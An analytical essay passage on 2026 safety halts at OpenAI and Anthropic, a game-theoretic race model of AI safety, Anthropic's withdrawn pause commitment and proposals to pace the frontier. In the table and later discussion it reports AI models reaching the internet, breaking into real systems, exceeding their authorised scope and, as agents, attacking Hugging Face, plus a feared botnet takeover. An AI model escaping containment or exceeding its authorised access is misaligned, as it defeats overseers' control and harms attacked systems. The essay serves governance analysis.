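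| From 7 August 2026 | OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Varied | Astra might be Critical | Yes |
| August 2026 | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks | Its models broke into real systems | No known requirement |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI: training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Arguably |
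| September 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | October release dropped | The model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Not stated |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Security and alignment not yet good enough | No known requirement |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until misuse detection improves | Misuse detection not yet good enough | No known requirement |

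Only the restrictions on Astra clearly followed from a threshold in a framework. OpenAI's August training pause had mixed causes, and Sonnet was delayed for a test of whether it had reached a threshold, which it had not. Four halts followed failures or attacks that the companies' safeguards had not prevented. In the other five cases, managers decided to wait, although no threshold or incident is known to have forced them to.

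These numbers are only a rough guide. Treating everything that happened at OpenAI in July and August as one halt would give a lower count. The September pause is also hard to classify. The framework requires adequate safeguards while OpenAI develops a Critical model, and the safeguards had just failed, so the framework arguably required the pause, but OpenAI gave the incident as its reason.

The scarcity of threshold halts may also mean that the frameworks are working well. Anthropic prepared the filters for Claude Opus 4 before it needed them, and released the model without any known delay. The four incidents make the frameworks harder to defend. All of them happened while the companies were training, testing or using models internally, where the written rules had been least demanding. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

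The cases also show that the companies keep a lot of discretion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives the company's leadership the final decision, on advice from its Safety Advisory Group, even when the framework sets a requirement. In every halt listed, the people who stopped the work also decided when it was safe to resume.

### Did the halts slow progress?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that safety concerns have delayed their work. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to Anthropic's releases, both inside the company and to customers, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both companies have a reason to overstate these delays and costs, but a company that sells the most capable models also has a reason not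 to advertise that it is falling behind.

#### Release dates

Releases hardly seemed to slow. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after warning that the model might be Critical. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three weeks after disclosing its own training pause. It released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* concludes that the November delay affected only a training run nobody can see, and that everything Anthropic could sell that quarter arrived on time.

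The observation is correct, but it is weak evidence of how much the halts slowed progress, because a product on sale today comes from earlier training. A pause in training delays or weakens the next model. Astra came out six days after OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement-learning run, so most of what that run produced will appear in a later model. The effect of Anthropic's November delay can't appear before 2027.

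Astra's release was probably delayed too. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its "plans to delay the release". But nobody outside the company knows the original date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

If OpenAI's two-week and 11-day training pauses affected the same runs, and the first began after 20 July, those runs stopped for 25 of the 73 days up to 1 October, or about a third of the time. Other research continued, so the company as a whole lost much less than a third of its progress in that period.

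Some safety measures keep using computing after work resumes. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models. With a fixed supply of computing, the company could do about 17 percent less of this work than before. The 20 percent overhead is far more than the 1 percent that Anthropic's latest filter adds to customers' requests, though the two systems do different jobs.

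#### The capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model 167 points, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 a year that Epoch calculated for the best models since September 2024, so these figures show no sign of a slowdown.

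The data could hardly show a slowdown from these halts, though. At 16 points a year, a two-week halt would lower the score by about 0.6 points, and an 11-day halt by about 0.5. Epoch's score for one older model, OpenAI's o1, differs by 0.4 points between two editions of its tables. Even a six-week delay would lower the score by less than 2 points. The data also end in early September, before OpenAI's second training pause and long before Anthropic's delay.

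Even a perfectly precise index could show an unchanged trend when safety halts had slowed progress, because the trend doesn't show how fast the models would have improved without the halts. Suppose that help from AI raises the rate of progress from 15 points a year to 20, but safety halts stop all work for a quarter of the year. The score still rises by 15 points that year, so the trend looks unchanged even though the halts reduced progress by 5 points.

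After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the speedup came from AI assistance. A speedup of that size could easily hide several weeks of lost training. It also means that the company now loses more capability progress with each week of delay than it did in 2025.

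The index also tracks the best model from any company. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its next training run. If one developer stops and another sets the next record, the frontier still advances, and the developer that stopped bears the loss.

Finally, delaying a model's release can reduce its benefit to the public without affecting the index. In April 2026 Anthropic published its own version of the index, with some private benchmarks added, in which Mythos Preview scored clearly above the earlier trend for Claude models (discussed in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*). However, the public had to wait until June for a model of that class.

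### Revenue and lead given up

Amodei claimed that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and linked to his October reply to a critic as support. The reply lists nine decisions that he said hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. They include Anthropic's role in California's SB 53 and its strict biology filters, which rivals sometimes use as a selling point against it.

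The most important example is the delay in releasing Mythos. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He measures the delay from February, when Anthropic first had a model of this class, to the general release in June.

Outsiders can confirm the nine weeks between the April announcement and the general release, but the February date comes from the company's own documents. The four months can't all count as a sacrifice, because every model needs some preparation before it goes on sale, and the shortage of computing power may also have contributed to the delay.

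The size of the lead is less certain. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Judged only by that model and that skill, Anthropic had been ahead for about eight months and had kept Mythos from general sale for half that time. This fits Amodei's description fairly well. But the analyst Ramez Naam, whose work Mowshowitz discusses, compared Anthropic's scores with Epoch's and found that Mythos had only moved Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. If he is right, Anthropic had less of a general lead to lose. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that the comparison means much.

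The loss from holding back the first Claude is even harder to estimate, because no one can calculate what the launch would have been worth.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages to itself and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice in ways that aren't obvious. The last possibility matters most for Amodei's claim, since a company gives up nothing by delaying a model it couldn't have released anyway.

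The November delay raises the same problem of evidence. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and nobody outside will see the new one. The newsletter nevertheless argues that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus in October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could have had legal consequences, so the delay is fairly credible. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay before its shares began trading, but not what the company lost by delaying.

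The rise in Anthropic's share price is not good evidence that investors saw no harm in the delay. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced it, but the stock was also joining MSCI's global share indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy it.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. Evaluators who could see training schedules as they were drawn up could report whether Anthropic moved a run from November to January, and whether the chips and data were ready in November.

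## What happens when rivals do not stop

Google was releasing new models in November 2026 while Anthropic postponed its next training run. A company that delays for safety can lose customers, staff and influence to one that doesn't, and its managers know this when they decide whether to keep a promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have written conditions about rivals into their frameworks. By late 2026, Amodei was asking for rules that would slow every developer at once.

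### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this pressure mathematically a decade before Anthropic published the first framework. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works as planned with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner builds an AI.

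The model has two more parameters. The first is μ, the greatest skill a team can have. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ. Skill usually decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can often win by dropping its precautions. The second is enmity, e. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

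Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others pick. If no team could do better by changing only its own choice, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. When no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, each team chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. With two teams, and with μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance is 80 percent.

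Cutting precautions looks more attractive to a team as more rivals join the race. A small cut improves the team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The cut also adds risk in the races the team would have won anyway, but there are fewer of these in a crowded field.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the results for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know every team's skill. The table applies their formulas to a few example values.

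| Teams | μ | e | Disaster risk, no skills known | Own skill known | All skills known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If each team knows only its own skill, weak teams take more risks to compensate. If all skills are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose e is 1, so each team places no value on a rival's victory, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team would drop to just under 0.2 to win, because it prefers a nearly 20 percent chance of success to the leader's victory. To prevent this, the leader drops to 0.3,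 where the second team could win only by giving up all precautions. The leader then wins, but a safety level of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but when μ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are rarely all weak.

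Today's developers are closer to the case in which all capabilities are public, since they test each other's systems and publish benchmark scores. In the model, information about rivals' capabilities is harmful, but an agreement to slow down requires information about their precautions. The result therefore doesn't mean that outside inspection is dangerous, though inspectors would have to report on precautions without revealing too much about capabilities.

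#### Can one team make a promise and keep it?

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that commits itself in advance, but the result can be calculated from their assumptions. In a race between two teams, with μ and e both 1 and no information about skill, one team promises complete safety and the other believes it. The second team's best reply is a safety level of about 0.82, with which it wins two races out of three. The overall chance of disaster is then 12 percent, compared with 50 percent when neither team commits itself.

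Even the careful team does better than in the ordinary equilibrium. It wins a third of the races, all safely. In the ordinary equilibrium it would win half the races but cause a disaster in half of those, so it would succeed in only a quarter of all races.

The first team has an incentive to break its promise, though. Once the second team has settled on 0.82, the first can raise its expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.43 by dropping to 0.70. The second team then does best to drop to 0.62, the first to 0.57, and so on down towards 0.5. Both would have been better off if the first team had been unable to break its promise, but a voluntary framework doesn't prevent that, because the company can rewrite it.

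With five teams, the same promise helps much less. It lowers the chance of disaster only from 80 percent to about 75 percent, because the other four teams keep racing one another and the careful team almost never wins. One company's restraint reduces the risk most when it has a single close rival.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, whereas real developers release a new AI system every few months and can recover from a late one. It also leaves out customers who might reject a careless product and governments that might intervene. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might have uncertain information about one another or different degrees of enmity, and that the race could unfold over time. But real developers face the same incentive to cut precautions when winning matters greatly and rivals are close.

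They also suggest that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, which would reduce enmity or the number of competitors. Teams that trusted each other enough could also agree to take more precautions than they would at equilibrium.

#### When better safety makes the race faster

Better safety research may not ease the problem. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues later examined its effects in what they called a safety-performance tradeoff model, in which each developer divides its effort between making its technology safer and making it perform better. Higher performance also makes the technology more dangerous. When a discovery makes safety easier to achieve, a developer can use the gain to push performance further, and the added danger cancels some of the safety benefit. Under some conditions, it can outweigh the benefit.

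A variation on the earlier race shows the effect. Two teams again compete, with μ and e both 1 and no information about skill. This time, researchers have made the technology itself safer, so a winner that takes no precautions causes a disaster 80 percent of the time instead of always.

| Disaster risk with no precautions | Risk if both teams stay at 0.5 | Safety level they actually choose | Resulting risk |
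|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 67% | 33% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0 | 25% |

In the second row, the technology is a fifth less dangerous, yet the race ends in disaster more often. Because each dropped precaution adds less risk, teams drop more of them. Safer technology lowers the overall risk only after teams have dropped every precaution.

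This example is extreme because a team gains nothing from a rival's success. Both models also assume that developers are free to choose any level of risk. A framework with a fixed standard is meant to prevent this adjustment by requiring the same protection however tempting the release. But the effect is plausible. Anthropic built better filters and then used that safety improvement to release a more capable model, as the permission reading describes. Whether the public ended up safer depends on whether the filters removed more danger than the new model added.

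### OpenAI's clause and its shorter tests

When OpenAI announced the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

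Publicly acknowledging a change is better than making it silently, but the last two conditions are weaker than they look. Suppose OpenAI requires filters that stop 99 of every 100 attacks, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose filters stop 70. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 75 and still be more careful than the rival. It could also argue that overall risk had hardly changed, because an attacker would use the rival's model anyway. That might well be true, but a third company could then make the same argument about OpenAI, and the least careful developer would have set the standard for all of them.

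In the timing model, the clause moves S, the date safeguards are ready, by changing how good they have to be. A developer can also move that date by testing for less time. The Financial Times reported in the same month that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had to check its latest models from months to days, which the newspaper's sources blamed on competitive pressure. The sources said testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. Some testers of the later o3 model had less than a week.

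OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, but they are less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to test for. The extra months with GPT-4 apparently gave testers time to find such dangers. The report relied on anonymous sources, and the shortened tests are not known to have missed anything serious in those models, so it is better evidence that OpenAI was under pressure to test quickly than that the shorter tests caused harm.

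Anthropic faced the same pressure that February, when Amodei refused his testers' offer to finish checking Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 72 hours. His refusal shows that a manager can resist this pressure, though in this case resisting it meant a delay of only a few days.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this commitment.

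In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For each capability threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, but says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists the circumstances in which competitors' behaviour would lead Anthropic to delay.

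| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can do so |
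| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's working definition of a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Models that can help to make weapons but don't meet this definition don't trigger the promises to delay, although Anthropic separately commits to maintain or improve its existing protections for them.

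The appendix leaves out the most dangerous case in the race model, a close contest with rivals who take few precautions. A team with a large lead can afford to be careful, and a team whose rivals are careful loses less by being careful too. Anthropic promises to delay in those two situations, but not when rivals are close and careless. The first promise also requires "clear" evidence and the second "strong" evidence, so if Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, neither promise obliges it to delay.

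If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by the risk that competitors already pose, it must still publish its comparison with them, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These requirements are more demanding than leaving the choice to the chief executive, but they govern how Anthropic explains a decision to proceed and do not prevent it from proceeding. The July 2026 version still has an appendix on Anthropic's commitments related to competitors.

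#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In its view, the world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy.

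Anthropic gives further reasons in its announcement. The company had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently claim that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. This ambiguity made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act when Anthropic reached a threshold. Meanwhile, federal lawmakers had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

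The third reason was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites RAND's SL5 security standard, which is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. RAND says meeting it is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from the national security community. By contrast, Anthropic says it was able to implement its ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs".

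Executives were blunter in the press. According to Semafor, one told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", while a board member defended a more flexible policy as preferable to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Firstpost reports that, in comments to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

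#### Was the old promise worth anything?

The argument for the change is that a promise nobody could keep was worth little. If Anthropic had reached a threshold before the required safeguards existed, it would have faced enormous pressure to break its promise or to interpret the requirements so loosely that it already met them. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The danger that it would weaken requirements in order to meet them is credible, because it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Admitting that it won't pause alone at least prevents the public from relying on a pause that wouldn't happen.

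Critics can answer that the pause was meant for this situation. METR wrote in 2023 that a policy might require an indefinite pause if protection depended on scientific advances that nobody could schedule. On that view, a safeguard being "currently not possible" is a reason to stop, and the promise would have been most valuable when Anthropic found it impossible to satisfy.

Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's promises were worth anything. He also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. This is a serious problem for a race to the top, because a rival that once had to explain why it was less strict than Anthropic could now point to Anthropic's own explanation.

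Anthropic also slightly overstates how absolute its old promise was. It says its previous policy applied regardless of whether other developers took the same precautions, but the October 2024 version already let it lower its required safeguards in response to a dangerous rival, an exception that the 2026 change made the general rule.

A lone pause could make the world less safe, but the existence of a race isn't enough to show that it would. In the examples above, one team's restraint reduced the danger a great deal with two teams and only a little with five, and it didn't increase the danger in either case. Anthropic's conclusion requires something those examples leave out, such as safety research that only a developer at the frontier would do and that its rivals would then use. If that research is valuable enough, staying in the race could be worth the added risk. Anthropic has an obvious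 interest in believing this, and it hasn't published an estimate of the research's value or of the added risk.

### From a dilemma to a slower frontier

In June 2026, four months after dropping the promise, Amodei wrote that every new technology "presents a dilemma between innovation and safety". He argued that regulation makes products less likely to do harm but can directly reduce their benefits and indirectly discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. OpenAI, by contrast, defines safety as a way of enabling benefits.

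He still thought the balance had shifted towards regulation, because Mythos Preview had shown that the risks were no longer hypothetical. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model only because of these dangers, with protection against political favouritism. He compared these models to aircraft, but said the most powerful systems might soon be more like nuclear materials and call for harsher measures. He thought it was too early for those measures.

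In September Amodei wrote that investment in preventing risks was no longer enough, and that developers had to slow the improvement of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This goes further than aviation regulation, under which a regulator can delay an aircraft but doesn't tell manufacturers to improve aircraft more slowly.

He had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

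Amodei also explained why he had rejected a slowdown in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he thought researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believed that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. This is a good reason to think a month of safety work is more useful now than it was in 2023, but a weaker reason for having rejected all delay then, since companies could have used the time to improve security or governments to write laws.

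His plan had three steps. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training and that "progress will still seem fast".

In the November essay, Amodei moved from agreement between companies to law. He proposed that legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without people), and pacing of the frontier. He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote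 that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever ceased to believe it could be built safely.

That last sentence has no exception for rivals, so it restores a little of what the company removed in February. But it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and it includes no test or threshold that would show they were wrong. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how he would discover that it can't.

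In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mostly be a minimum, leaving states free to go further, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. He added that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and the framework of the company he headed had just provided an example of why.

#### What the prospectus says about pacing alone

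According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter the prospectus covers came from models less than six months old. A developer that relies this heavily on new models can't simply keep selling its current one while it spends a year on safety.

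In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own. In his reading, it will admit the embedded evaluators but considers the remaining steps useless unless the whole industry takes them. He also reads recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan, and the company says it must achieve this or lose to its rivals. Anthropic concedes in the same filing, CBS News reports, that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Together, these passages suggest that Anthropic expects to fall behind unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which may outpace its safeguards.

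The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* identifies a similar circular problem in an earlier draft, in which Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, and that more powerful AI is more likely to behave in unexpected and dangerous ways.

Yet Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus that it had delayed its next model on its own. The two positions are compatible if the company will accept a delay of weeks on its own but not a lasting reduction in speed. Its lead may be too small for a longer delay. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by about four months.

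### The responses to a coordinated slowdown

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", promised to admit evaluators as well, and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

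Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This is almost the reverse of what Amodei proposed. Capability progress would continue inside the companies, including any use of AI to build better AI, while customers waited for the benefits. Withholding new capabilities could reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models under test.

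Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less willing. In September 2026, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and had pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. This is close to Anthropic's 2023 position that each developer can stop when it finds a problem and otherwise carry on. That approach works if every developer looks hard for problems and a short delay is enough to solve them.

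Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown outright, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Each government's suspicion gives the other a reason to keep going, as high enmity does in the race model. Neither the talks with China nor the voluntary accord that Trump agreed to soon afterwards limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

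Amodei says the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it can slow China by other means, such as restrictions on chips. Mowshowitz agrees and would go further. If they are right, American companies could slow down somewhat without a treaty, but only until they used up their lead. The third step of the plan would then become necessary.

#### Competition law

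Competition law makes it legally risky for companies to agree on their own to slow down. It restricts agreements between rivals to hold back production, and a joint promise to train less capable models might look like one. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". It argues that uncertainty about the law discourages such cooperation. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.

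Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this charge most fully. It argues that heavy rules would crush new companies while rich ones could afford to comply, and that Anthropic would profit most. It also questions whether evaluators are independent, citing connections between METR's funders and Anthropic, and says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for the same work.

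These critics are right to examine who would benefit, and an evaluator who depends on Anthropic for so much money has a reason to be lenient. But slowing work on the most advanced models would not obviously help the companies that lead it. If Anthropic and OpenAI improved their models more slowly and smaller developers didn't, the smaller ones would catch up. The rules would protect the leaders only if they burdened everyone alike, and Anthropic's framework says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Anthropic also promises to remain subject to lawsuits and stricter state laws, which would be odd if it were trying to form a cartel. The details of a bill would be much better evidence of who would benefit than either side's description of its motives.

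#### Why these companies?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's account of the danger. He agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and thinks that regulation can change those incentives, but he objects to who would be in charge. Anthropic was winning the race Amodei complained about and was preparing to sell its shares to the public on the promise of an enormous market.

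In a summary of the article in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf writes that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and notes that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay the share offering. Karpf also criticises the comparison between embedded evaluators and supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company can report that the company is breaking its promises, but can't make it stop.

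This criticism fits the race model well. In that model, the careful team needed something to keep it from breaking its promise, and a witness is only part of that. A witness might be enough if customers, recruits or rival companies would punish a broken promise. The reaction to Anthropic's policy change in February isn't encouraging, since critics noticed at once but the company's sales kept growing.

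The objection is weaker against the November essay, in which Amodei asked for legislation and warned against relying on self-regulation. Karpf's question still applies to the period before any law exists, which may be long. By the end of November Amodei had published only an early outline, and the president who would have to sign a bill had rejected its main purpose.

### Has Amodei taken back the earlier claim?

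His best argument is in his September essay. He describes Anthropic's aim since its founding as "a middle way", showing that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, and then says he has become convinced that this is not enough. If safeguards had been keeping up with capabilities, there would have been no need to slow capabilities down. If developers coordinate and each takes an extra year, none of them loses its place, but the whole field is still a year later.

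On the other side, Amodei never promised that safety would take no time. The first RSP provided for a pause, and Anthropic had already held back its first Claude in 2022. He can say he is applying the same principle to new facts, since AI now improves faster and so reaches dangerous levels before the safeguards are ready. He also still expects the benefits, repeating in the September essay that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He believes a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

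Both arguments are sound because they concern different claims. One claim is that safety need not delay capability progress. He never quite stated this, but he has in effect retracted it, since he now wants slower progress for its own sake and a law to bring it about. The other is that a careful company can keep up with its rivals. That claim still stands, but now only if the rivals slow down too. This condition wasn't part of the argument in 2023, when good practice was supposed to spread by example.

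Only a version of the low-cost reading remains without any such condition, namely that a year or two is a small delay to accept for much safer AI. It would lengthen a period of 5 to 10 years by 10 to 40 percent. Many people would accept that to avoid a catastrophe, but someone waiting for a treatment might not call it small.

It is still unclear how much of Amodei's position depends on coordination. Mowshowitz relays Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei answered yes, his only reason not to stop would be that his rivals might continue. If he answered no, he would have to defend continuing by appealing to AI's benefits and his belief that it can be made safe.
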